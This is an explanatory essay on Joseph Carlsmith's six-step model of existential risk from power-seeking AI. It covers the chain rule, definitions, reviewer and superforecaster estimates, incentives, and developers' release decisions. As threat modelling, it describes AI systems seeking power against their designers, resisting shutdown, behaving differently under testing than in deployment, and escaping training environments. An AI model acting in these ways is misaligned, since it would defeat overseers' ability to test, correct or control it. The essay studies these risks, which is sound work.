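# Building, deployment and correction in probability models of AI catastrophe

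## The six-step model and the people who put numbers on it

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could permanently harm humanity, and a few have tried to estimate how likely that is. One method is to break the catastrophe into a series of steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. The method is popular partly because it exposes disagreements. One person may doubt that anyone will build dangerous systems, while another expects firms to fix every fault in time. Both may arrive at a low probability of catastrophe for different reasons, which only their estimates for the separate steps would show.

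Some steps in such a model are about whether a certain kind of AI is feasible and how hard it is to make safe. Others are about whether companies and governments will build the systems, whether they will release them despite warnings, and what they will do when something goes wrong. A forecaster has to assign probabilities to these human decisions too, and it is less clear what evidence to use for them.

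The most closely examined model of this kind has six steps and comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. Twelve reviewers and a panel of experienced forecasters later gave their own probabilities for his steps, so readers can compare their views step by step.

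### Conditional probability and the chain rule

Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain on Saturday and that, if it rains, there is a 50% chance that the organisers cancel a cricket match. The chance that it rains and they cancel is 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%. The 50% here is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing given that another has come true. Mathematicians write it P(cancel | rain) and read the bar as "given". The chain rule is the general form of the calculation:

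P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

With a third event the rule becomes P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), and it extends in the same way to any number of steps. The rule is exact even when the steps are not independent, because each probability is conditional on all the steps before it.

Forecasters can still misapply the rule. Say the organisers also cancel 2% of matches on dry days. The overall chance of a cancelled match on Saturday is then 16.4% (15% from wet weather and 1.4% from dry). Someone who multiplies the 30% chance of rain by 16.4%, instead of by the 50% chance of cancellation if it rains, gets about 5%, a third of the correct 15%. They have not imagined a Saturday on which it is already raining. Critics of multi-step models suspect that people often make this mistake with long chains of steps, and call it the multiple-stage fallacy.

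A product of steps gives the probability of only one route to an outcome. The 15% in the example covers only cancellation because of rain, but the match could also be cancelled for other reasons. For the same reason, Carlsmith describes estimates from his six premises as lower bounds, even for the kind of catastrophe he has in mind.

### The terms of the model

Carlsmith takes his idea of an existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith words it more loosely, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the ways human civilisation could realistically develop. Extinction is the obvious case. A future in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them may be another, and most of the model is about how that could happen. He leaves the definition loose on purpose. It is hard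 to say, for example, whether a very good future should count as part of humanity's potential just because a totalitarian regime could choose it.

The systems that worry him have three properties, and he calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

Advanced capability means that a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and business strategy. The system can consist of many smaller ones working together. Carlsmith does not require it to match people at everything, and he deliberately set the bar low enough that some APS systems might not pose much of a threat, even in large numbers.

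A system does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, qualifies, but a thermostat does not. The definition does not require the system to maximise a mathematical function or have one fixed goal in all circumstances.

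A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the physical world. AlphaGo plans well at Go but models nothing beyond the board. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off.

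Misaligned power-seeking is the behaviour that makes APS systems dangerous in the model. Carlsmith uses the term for an AI gaining or keeping power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives rather than an ordinary malfunction. Power is anything, such as money, computing resources or influence over people, that helps many different agents pursue many different ends. He contrasts such an AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to prevent the clean-up.

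The usual explanation for why a system would seek power is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power is useful for nearly any objective, so capable planners will tend to want it whatever their other goals. Philosophers still dispute this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the thesis and that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish one.

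In Carlsmith's estimates, a system needs to be safe only on the inputs it would actually meet in use. Its safety depends on its objectives, its capabilities and the circumstances in which people place it. A system with flawed objectives counts as aligned for this purpose if it never gets a worthwhile opportunity to seek power, so developers can succeed by limiting or monitoring a system as well as by giving it better goals.

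Deployment is the point when a system leaves development and testing and gains influence on the real world. A warning shot is an early, containable case of misaligned power-seeking that gives evidence of a wider problem. Correction means noticing misaligned power-seeking and preventing the system from gaining or keeping the power it seeks.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Each step below is conditional on all the steps before it. The percentages are the credences, or degrees of belief, that Carlsmith gave in April 2021.

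1. Timelines, 65%. By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives, 80%. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment Difficulty, 40%. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not engage in misaligned power-seeking in practice than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy, at least on the surface.
4. High-Impact Failures, 65%. Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways with very large effects, on the order of more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
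5. Disempowerment, 40%. Some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe, 95%. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. The chance that APS systems are feasible and that there are strong incentives to build them is 52%. Alignment Difficulty cuts this to 21%, High-Impact Failures to 14% and Disempowerment to a little over 5%, after which Catastrophe changes almost nothing. The 40% for Disempowerment is Carlsmith's probability for a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Reading it as his overall probability that AI will disempower humanity overstates that probability by a factor of more than seven.

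Carlsmith's "incentives" do not depend on what anyone would ideally prefer. If people will buy tables, and a maker can only build flammable ones, then there are incentives to build flammable tables, even though customers would rather have fireproof ones. He describes this step as incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems at the start of the report, but only to "build" them in the section with the probabilities. Alignment Difficulty compares safe systems with unsafe ones, so it could be false either because safe systems are easy to make or because unsafe ones are so obviously unsafe that nobody wants to use them. The $1 trillion in High-Impact Failures (in 2021 dollars) is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but well below the $16 trillion he cites as an estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States.

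A step is social if its truth depends mainly on what people, firms and governments choose to do, and technical if it depends mainly on what can be built and how hard it is to make safe. Timelines is mostly technical. High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment are largely social, because both require that people failed to prevent or correct something. Incentives and Alignment Difficulty are mixed, the latter because a system's attractiveness depends on buyers, regulators and courts as well as on its design. Catastrophe is substantially a question of ethics, as Carlsmith later wrote in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), so it fits neither category.

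He did not hold the 5% very firmly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* reports that the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40% when he used low-end and high-end values for every step. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind that day. He did not think he had worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, but he gave numbers because he thought a phrase such as "significant risk" would be even less informative.

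The estimate is also lower because of its date and scope. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right, and he says a later date would raise the total. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit the premises, such as a developer building dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to do so. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people or misaligned systems do fatal damage without seeking power.

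In May 2022 he added a note to the report that raised his total to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate steps, so the six credences from 2021 no longer multiply to his stated total. Raising both Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment from 40% to 57% is one of many changes that would close the gap, but he does not say which steps had changed.

Carlsmith later prepared a version less than half as long for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection (Carlsmith 2023, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*). The overall estimate did not change. Riley Harris's *Summary* of the shorter version, on which he asked Carlsmith for feedback in October 2023, reports it as greater than 10% by 2070. Harris suggests treating the argument as an account of a worldview in which the risk is high, or as a rough quantitative model that readers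 can work through with their own numbers, as others were already doing.

### Two rounds of outside forecasts

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review a draft of the report in writing and give their own probabilities. In December 2021, Carlsmith published the reviews that reviewers agreed to make public, along with his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Twelve are now public, including Eli Lifland's, which Carlsmith added in October 2022, and Ben Levinstein's, which he added in July 2023. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to release it in that format.

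The reviewers come from several fields. Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Ben Garfinkel studies AI governance, Neel Nanda studies the internal workings of neural networks, and Lifland is a forecaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI. The remaining two are anonymous, one a software engineer on an AI research team and the other an academic computer scientist. The reviewers are not a random sample, so an average of their answers would be weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

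Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, ran the other exercise. Superforecasters are people selected for an unusually accurate record on short-term forecasting questions. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the exchange collapsed. Open Philanthropy describes a contract of $231,000. The foundation employed the report's author, chose the reviewers and paid the forecasters, but the forecasters' answers do not seem to match those of its own analyst.

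In 2022, twenty-one superforecasters, ten with expertise in AI and eleven without, read the report and completed a survey alone. The survey was very similar to the one the earlier reviewers had completed, with an added question on whether multiplying the steps gave them a different answer than estimating the total directly. Twelve more superforecasters then joined them on a shared platform, where they could question one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Good Judgment reopened the questions for final updates in spring 2023.

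The table shows the numbers from both exercises beside Carlsmith's. All figures are percentages, and each step's probability is conditional on the steps to its left, except where noted below.

| Forecaster | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall, by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith (April 2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
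| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Soares | 85 | see note | see note | see note | see note | see note | over 77 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
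| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | over 99 (unclear) | 50 | none given | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| Superforecasters (median, May 2023) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

Soares did not use all six steps. He gave 95% to a premise like Alignment Difficulty, conditional on Timelines alone, and 95% to existential catastrophe from deployed systems, conditional on both Timelines and that premise. The anonymous computer scientist's Timelines figure may be a slip for something above 0.99%, and their very low number for Catastrophe may come from misreading the premise. The overall column gives each person's own estimate, which did not have to equal the product of their steps. Kokotajlo's is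 well above that product. Lifland's 30% is for power-seeking AI specifically; he gave 35 to 40% for existential catastrophe of any kind involving AI.

Everyone in the table was responding to the same report, but their totals range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Matching totals can also hide disagreement about the individual steps. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both end at 2%, but Wallace thinks APS systems are unlikely to be feasible by 2070 and expects serious trouble if they are. The engineer is nearly sure they will be feasible and puts the chance of a trillion-dollar failure at 10%. A sudden advance in AI capability should therefore raise Wallace's total far more than the engineer's.

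Others have run the model without publishing every step. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the report in the Alignment Newsletter, put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He later decided that he had underestimated High-Impact Failures and moved to about 4%. He attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith's estimate mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies, and he thought it tiny compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

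### Why there are two sets of superforecaster medians

The medians in the public spreadsheet of individual superforecaster answers do not match the bottom row of the table. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* explains that the two sets come from different stages. The spreadsheet contains the forecasts that people made in isolation. The table's May 2023 figures are the medians of everyone's last forecast, after discussion on the platform, the arrival of new forecasters and the final update. Because they cover more people and later opinions, they are the better guide to what the panel concluded, while the spreadsheet is more useful for seeing what forecasters thought before they had influenced one another.

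Carlsmith also made small changes to the spreadsheet after talking to Good Judgment. One AI expert had given two forecasts under two definitions of strategic awareness, which distorted the median, so Carlsmith averaged them. One non-expert was recorded in the original data as answering 0.01% on several questions where, judging by the written review, a different entry seemed right, such as "less than 0.5%" or no answer.

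The panel's six step medians multiply to only about 0.2%, while its overall estimate is 1%. This difference is not an error in the table, because the panel answered separate questions about the steps and the total. The median for each question may come from a different person, and the product of the medians need not equal the median total.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters supplementary questions about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, but an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by then. The two estimates are compatible because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith doubts that this difference justifies so large a gap. The forecasters also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070. This is consistent with their 1% estimate, because the 6% figure covers another 130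 years and assumes that the technology exists.

The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith had in 2021 that APS systems would be feasible, that there would be strong incentives to build them and that safe ones would be much harder to make. Their overall estimate was still lower than his because they gave lower probabilities to the last three steps, High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe. Carlsmith shifted somewhat in their direction, but not far. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk below his figure, and he had not found the written arguments very persuasive. He was also unsure how much a record on short-term questions should count for events decades away. He was least inclined to defer on Catastrophe, where the panel's 40% was as much a moral judgement as a forecast.

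## Whether strong incentives mean dangerous systems get built

The Incentives step, to which Carlsmith gave 80% in 2021, is about whether there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, not whether anyone will build them. It is easy to misread as a claim that someone will try to build agentic AI, a much broader class, which would make the 80% look strangely low. Carlsmith sets no threshold for "strong", in money or in number of buyers, so two forecasters can agree about the market and still give different probabilities.

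### What counts as an incentive

Carlsmith counts three quite different things as incentives to build systems with agentic planning and strategic awareness. Buyers may want such systems because these properties are useful. The cheapest available way to build something else that buyers want may also produce these properties. Or they may emerge in any sufficiently sophisticated system, whether or not its developers were aiming for them.

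Only usefulness is an incentive in the everyday sense. The other two count because demand for a product also creates an incentive to produce whatever comes with the cheapest way of making it, as with flammable tables. A company that only wants its accounts done may end up paying for an AI system that plans strategically, because that is the cheapest system a developer knows how to train for the job. On this definition, public dislike of dangerous AI does not make the step false unless it changes what developers stand to gain.

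Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. Planning helps most in complicated, unfamiliar situations that leave little room for trial and error. Much valuable work takes place in such situations, including bringing a product to market, running a scientific experiment, and winning an election or a war. This work also requires understanding what other people are likely to do and what means of influence are available, which is close to what he means by strategic awareness. The argument extends beyond robots and systems that act without supervision. A system that only answers questions might answer them better if it planned what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue.

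The argument from available techniques is that many useful tasks offer few examples to learn from, so developers may do better to train a single system with a broad picture of the world and adapt it to each task than to automate the tasks one at a time. Training on large amounts of internet text, already common in 2021, also makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own situation. The argument from by-products is that if developers optimise a system hard enough to predict text, it might start to plan internally without their noticing. It might also work out strategically important facts from information that looked harmless.

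Ben Garfinkel, the AI governance researcher among the reviewers, also arrived at 80%, but for different reasons. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he called available techniques the main justification he found compelling. He thinks learning alone could in principle produce any behaviour that planning can, so systems that plan aren't inherently more useful. A version of AlphaGo with no ability to look ahead would match the standard version if it had enough experience. But in many domains a system can't get enough practice in the real world, and programmers can't write a good simulation of every domain by hand. Developers therefore gain a lot by letting a system use simulations it has at least partly built itself.

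Carlsmith replied that some tasks seem impossible without planning. His example is a system that has a limited time to build a working car on a new planet, using whatever strange materials it finds there. It is hard to see how it could succeed without predicting the results of its actions and choosing between them. The disagreement is partly about words, since Garfinkel mostly means planning as a way to improve a system's general rule for acting, while Carlsmith means something a system does when it decides what to do next. In either sense, giving up planning puts a developer at a disadvantage, which is all the Incentives step requires.

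Garfinkel was less sure that planning emerges as a by-product. He thought the most relevant evidence would be whether certain models perform dramatically better with more "time to think". Developers have since built models that do. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through a problem at length before answering, and its results improve when it has more time. But OpenAI trained it to reason this way, so o1 is better evidence that extended reasoning is useful than that planning emerges as a by-product.

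### Could specialised systems do the work instead?

Carlsmith's remaining 20% comes mainly from the possibility that agentic planning and strategic awareness are not very useful, even for tasks that seem to call for them. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't obviously require either. Specialisation has advantages in an automated economy, as it does in a factory, and a specialist may not need to know much about the wider world. He also thinks people have often been wrong when they argued that machines would need an ability for a task because humans use it. Self-driving cars on the road in 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that one might have expected them to need.

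Carlsmith gives two social reasons for doubt: developers might prefer other kinds of AI because agents are dangerous, or because people might be able to wrong them. He gives neither much weight, since some developers will care less than others. Most of the uncertainty in his estimate for Incentives is therefore about engineering and cost rather than what society wants. He expects systems without the APS properties to be important in any case, but the step would be false only if they did nearly all of the valuable work.

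Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is the best-known case for such a future. Drexler expects advanced AI to look like a large collection of services, each developed for particular tasks, rather than a single agent with goals of its own. Carlsmith points out that many of Drexler's arguments are about agents that improve themselves or pursue unbounded goals, and an APS system need not do either.

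Carlsmith also shows how a collection of services can turn into an agent. Suppose a company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect earnings, and another generates plans that score well on that prediction. A third estimates whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. Together the systems try to maximise earnings within the law, though none of them does so alone. The combined system plans, and if its models are good enough it also has strategic awareness, which makes it an APS system. Humans could do some of the parts themselves, which would be a useful check, but Carlsmith expects pressure to replace them as the rest of the system gets faster.

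Garfinkel thinks this difference in structure may matter a great deal. Work on the International Space Station has involved thousands of people and many separate pieces of software, and he would bet that automated engineering will keep a significant degree of that modularity. If so, the design of institutions may be a better guide to the risks than human psychology or evolution. Serious misalignment might come from how developers connect the models rather than how they train each one, and keeping humans involved at certain points looks more promising. He also suggests that the definition of an APS system might leave out a loose network of thousands of distinct models.

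Carlsmith agreed with much of this. He wrote that Google is an agent in some sense, but that predicting its behaviour as if it were a very large human would often go wrong. But he did not accept that modularity removes the problem, because if developers have to use machine learning even for basic cognitive tasks, a lot of the important thinking will happen inside the modules, where it may be no easier to inspect.

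Garfinkel gave the Incentives step 80%, so he was not using modularity to deny it. Modularity bears more on how hard the systems would be to control, which belongs under Alignment Difficulty. His narrower definition of APS systems would still make Incentives less likely, because some of the demand would go to loose networks that no longer counted as APS systems. The total probability would then fall without the world becoming any safer, because the calculation would leave out any danger those networks posed.

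### Why the reviewers disagreed

The lowest estimate for Incentives is David Thorstad's 20%. His main objections include a request for more clarity about agentic planning and about how much strategic awareness a system must have. A low estimate fits that concern, because fewer valuable tasks require a system that meets a more demanding definition. His total of 0.00002% is so small mainly because he gives 0.1% to Alignment Difficulty and 0.5% to Disempowerment. Raising Incentives to 100% would increase the total only to about 0.0001%.

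Three reviewers gave 50%. The anonymous software engineer thought demand for machine-learning products might slow, a doubt more about the market than about agents. The anonymous computer scientist had reservations about the definition of APS systems and wanted more discussion of the present and future technologies around them. Neel Nanda's main objections were to other parts of the report, such as its short treatment of timelines and its assumption that people who deploy AI weigh costs and benefits rationally. Replacing his 50% with Carlsmith's 80% would raise the product of his steps from 9% to about 14%.

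The superforecasters' median is 90%, which leaves half as much doubt as Carlsmith's 80%. Even someone who is sure of the demand for capable agents could go no higher than about 90%, because by the time developers can build APS systems, they may have found a more competitive design that narrowly fails the definition. Its models of the world might not represent what it would gain from power over people, for example. Strong incentives to build APS systems might then appear only after other machines had taken over most intellectual work.

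### Demand for agents since 2021

When Carlsmith wrote the report, existing AI systems mostly lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. He thought this might be a clue about which systems would matter economically. The clue is weaker now because developers are openly trying to build AI agents and sell them to businesses.

How much this proves depends partly on what "strong" means. If spending more than $1 billion a year on the attempt is enough, the incentives are probably strong already. A forecaster who means a much larger sum, or who counts only the demand for APS systems when they become feasible, can still doubt this.

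Present demand for agents doesn't settle whether there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. Companies use the word "agent" for software that carries out a task over several stages, such as handling a customer's refund. Such a product may have no useful model of power and may be worse than a good employee. We also can't tell from today's sales whether the same work will need an APS system once developers know how to build one, or whether a cheaper specialised system will be doing it by then. Even so, the effort developers now put into agents is a good reason to go above Carlsmith's 80%, towards the superforecasters' 90%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the products people want will meet all three parts of his definition of an APS system.

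### The missing decision to build

Carlsmith's model includes no separate probability that anyone will decide to build an APS system if Incentives is true and companies stand to make a great deal of money from such systems. The next step, Alignment Difficulty, compares how hard it would be to build safe and unsafe systems. High-Impact Failures then concerns systems that people have already deployed.

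Carlsmith doesn't think the decision to build is automatic. He writes in his introduction that people will probably be in a position to create agents as capable as themselves "if we so choose", and he names deliberate choice as one of the things that could prevent them from getting that far. If nobody builds APS systems, nobody can deploy them, and High-Impact Failures is false. The 35% chance he gives to its being false therefore has to cover worlds where nobody builds the systems, worlds where developers build them but never release them, and worlds where people deploy them and they behave well or do less than a trillion dollars of damage.

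A forecaster could also account for a ban at an earlier step. If heavy penalties made APS systems unprofitable, the forecaster might reasonably say that the strong incentives had gone and lower the probability of Incentives instead. The wording of the steps does not make clear which step should include a ban, so a forecaster could count it twice or forget it. Some other models of AI risk avoid this problem by giving a ban its own step.

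### Technologies that people held back from

People have held back from technologies that looked attractive before. Carlsmith gives several examples, which he presents as impressions rather than researched histories. The United States and some other countries cut back significantly on nuclear power, partly because of well-known accidents, and possibly to their own harm. He thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more proliferation and use of nuclear weapons by 2021 than actually occurred. People have also held back from human cloning and some kinds of human genetic engineering, mostly for ethical reasons. Chemical weapons may be another case, since he thinks armies used them less in combat in the Second World War than in the First.

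AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected cases of this kind, which it calls "resisted technological temptations". Its co-founder Katja Grace argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. Her examples of restraint include the moratorium that biologists organised in the 1970s on some recombinant DNA experiments. She also questioned whether the incentives are as strong as they look. If an AI system would kill everyone, including its developer, the developer gains nothing by finishing it before a rival does.

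Grace's point about incentives applies only to developers who believe the system is dangerous. Those who think they have made it safe, or that the warnings are exaggerated, still see a large reward. Carlsmith counts incentives by what people will pay for and what developers can make, so the step can be true even when building the system would be a terrible mistake for everyone involved.

The precedents also differ in how closely they match the decision at issue. Human cloning is the closest in timing, because people turned away from it before any disaster. But few people want a cloned child, and a country gains no military or commercial advantage from cloning people. Nuclear power has much larger benefits, but a country that gives it up can burn coal or gas instead, and other countries kept building reactors. Nuclear weapons offered governments an enormous advantage, yet only a handful acquired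 them. A similar result for AI would still leave High-Impact Failures quite possible, because that step requires only some deployed systems to cause the damage, and a few developers could supply them.

The usual reply to the precedents is that AI offers larger rewards to more actors. The rewards are large almost by definition, because Carlsmith defines advanced capability as excelling at tasks that bring significant power. Garfinkel, summarizing the argument in his answers for Open Philanthropy, explains that the number of actors matters because as more groups decide independently whether to make or use a risky system, it becomes more likely that at least one will misjudge the danger or have extreme preferences. If ten groups decided independently and each had a 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all of them would refrain would be about 35%. With twenty groups, it would be about 12%.

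Real groups don't decide independently, and there may not be many of them. A law can stop every company in a country at once, and a treaty can bind several countries. The software engineer among the reviewers objected to comparisons with climate change, arguing that far more actors can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems. Carlsmith notes that training the most advanced systems is likely to take enormous resources and that a chip factory costs billions of dollars. If that remains true, governments would have few developers and suppliers to watch. But if the cost of building APS systems falls quickly, there will be more developers and a ban will be harder to enforce.

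Carlsmith brings in his historical cases when he discusses how people might respond to AI systems that have already done harm, and nuclear power fits that use well. But to prevent anyone from building APS systems in the first place, governments would have to act on a forecast, when the systems looked profitable and had not yet hurt anyone. Cloning shows that societies can sometimes do this, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do it when a rival country stood to gain from going ahead.

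A forecaster can easily slip into assuming that technology follows incentives, though the model does not strictly assume it. Someone who goes straight from Incentives to Alignment Difficulty may imagine a world in which APS systems exist and estimate High-Impact Failures for that world alone. Suppose a forecaster accepts Carlsmith's figures but has forgotten to allow for a 10% chance that nobody builds APS systems, given that the first three steps are true. High-Impact Failures should then be 58.5% instead of 65%, which lowers the total from 5.1% to 4.6%. To lower it to 1%, the forecaster would have to think universal restraint was about 80% likely. None of the precedents supports a number that high for a technology with such large rewards, and the nuclear weapons case counts against it.

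## Why a misaligned system would be deployed

Carlsmith considers an objection to his own argument. People would stop flying if planes crashed all the time, and developers would similarly have reason not to release an AI system that is going to seek power. Even if safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, developers can keep the unsafe ones off the market, and one would expect them to take more care as the stakes rise.

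Ordinary products give the objection some support. If a company can't give its house-cleaning robots the right objectives, and they might kill people's cats, it will struggle to sell any. Carlsmith expected self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they were in wide use. He also thought that something like misalignment had made GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, less useful. GPT-3 had learned a good deal of basic medicine, but users found it hard to get that knowledge out because OpenAI had trained it to predict text, not to help people.

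Failures after release can also be very expensive. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. (Carlsmith dates the crashes to 2017, but they happened in 2018 and 2019.) Yet Boeing sold the plane even though it had every reason to avoid such losses. The threat of losses can keep a dangerous product off the market only if the maker realises that the product is dangerous.

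Carlsmith accepts much of the objection. He doesn't expect anyone to deliberately release a system that already misbehaves so badly that it is useless. He worries about systems that do what their developers want during testing and seek power later, in circumstances the tests didn't cover.

### How a developer decides

In Carlsmith's simple model of the decision, people at a company, laboratory or government have an APS system that will seek power in unintended ways if they deploy it. They can release it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. Their choice depends on how likely they think it is that the system is misaligned, and on the benefits and drawbacks they care about in either case.

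He doesn't write the model as an equation, but a simple version shows how the parts fit together. Let p be the probability that the developer gives to the system being misaligned. Let B be what the developer gains if the system behaves well, and C the developer's net loss if it does not. Compared with doing nothing, releasing the system looks worthwhile when

(1 − p) × B > p × C

which is the same as saying that p is below B / (B + C). If a company expects to gain $10 billion from a system that works and to lose $40 billion from one that seeks power, it will release the system as long as it thinks the chance of misalignment is below 20%.

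The p in this formula is the developer's own estimate. Carlsmith assumes for the sake of argument that the system is misaligned, so an all-knowing developer would set p at 100%. Real developers may set it much lower, for example because they did little testing, had poor tools for it, or released the system into situations very different from the tests. Their estimate also depends on their past experience of such problems and their general ability to reason from evidence.

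Carlsmith lists several things that can count towards B: profit, power, prestige, the excitement of a scientific advance, and the chance to cure diseases or design cleaner technology. A developer may also want to keep up with a competitor, or to stop someone else from deploying a similar system first. Reasons against deploying include lawsuits, regulation, a damaged reputation, lost customers, harm to the decision-makers and their families, and concern for everyone else.

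A misaligned system can still deliver some of the benefits. A company can earn money from it for a year before anything goes wrong, which makes the net loss C smaller. The decision-makers may also expect to contain any power-seeking, or think it will happen only rarely and on a small scale. A developer can therefore suspect that a system is misaligned and still favour releasing it.

Release is often gradual. OpenAI first gave a few people access to GPT-3 and then offered wider access through a service it still controlled. Carlsmith treats deployment as a single moment to keep his model simple, but in practice developers make many small decisions to give a system more influence. A system could also gain influence without any such decision by breaking out of its training environment, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment.

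### Competition and costs that fall on others

A developer doesn't bear all the harm its system could do. In the example above, the company loses $40 billion if the system seeks power. Suppose the public as a whole, including the company, would gain $100 billion from a system that works and lose $1 trillion from one that doesn't. For the public, the release is worthwhile only if the chance of misalignment is below about 9%. If the chance is between about 9% and 20%, the company can expect to gain from the release even though the public as a whole can expect to lose.

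Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality. Carlsmith compares the externality of deploying a dangerous AI system to climate change, where the people who emit carbon dioxide don't bear most of the damage. But he notes that the harm to any one emitter is usually small and distant, whereas the people who release a dangerous AI system could be among its early victims. Similarly, someone working on a virus that could kill everybody has a strong personal reason to keep it in the laboratory.

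The danger to developers themselves gives them less reason to hold back a system when each release adds only a little to that danger. A developer may correctly believe that its own system is unlikely to do much harm, yet many such systems together could do enormous harm. People have also knowingly risked their lives for power, glory, military victory and scientific discovery, so the prospect of personal disaster will not deter everyone, particularly if they think the risk is small.

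Competition makes waiting more expensive. Suppose the company would lose $5 billion to a rival if it held its system back for more tests. It would then release the system if the chance of misalignment were below 30%, instead of 20%, even though the system would be no safer. If its rival makes the same calculation, each company's haste gives the other more reason to hurry. Safety work also takes time away from making the next system more capable, so a careful developer may have to either lower its standards or stop competing.

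The pharmaceutical industry is Carlsmith's main counter-example. The first company to sell a new kind of drug can gain a large advantage, but drug companies don't generally compete by cutting safety to the minimum they can survive. He suggests that regulation, legal liability and the market have raised that minimum to a tolerable level. The same could happen with AI. He thinks abstract models of races are a poor guide to what real companies and governments will do.

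The comparison with drugs has its limits, though. A drug company can test a medicine on a sample of patients and learn a good deal about how it will affect similar patients later, because the medicine doesn't act differently in a trial. An AI system with strategic awareness might behave differently when tested, and its developers may also change its capabilities or access after the trial. Rules that require testing are less useful when the tests are a poor guide to how the system will behave once deployed.

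### The number of developers

Carlsmith expects that once a few groups can build APS systems, more will be able to over time unless someone prevents it. The chance that every group will refrain from a risky release then falls, as it does with the decision to build.

Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of a careless release. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one careless release is about 40% with ten developers and about 79% with thirty.

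This result depends mostly on the assumption that the developers are independent. If they were instead perfectly correlated, so that either all of them are careless or none is, the chance of at least one careless release would be 5%, whether there are ten developers or thirty.

Reality is probably somewhere between the two. For example, the difficulty of making an APS system safe is the same for every developer. Suppose there is an 80% chance that safety is fairly easy and a 20% chance that it is hard, and that each developer has a 1% chance of a careless release if it is easy and a 21% chance if it is hard. The average for a single developer is still 5%. If the developers are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one careless release is about 26% with ten developers and about 41% with thirty.

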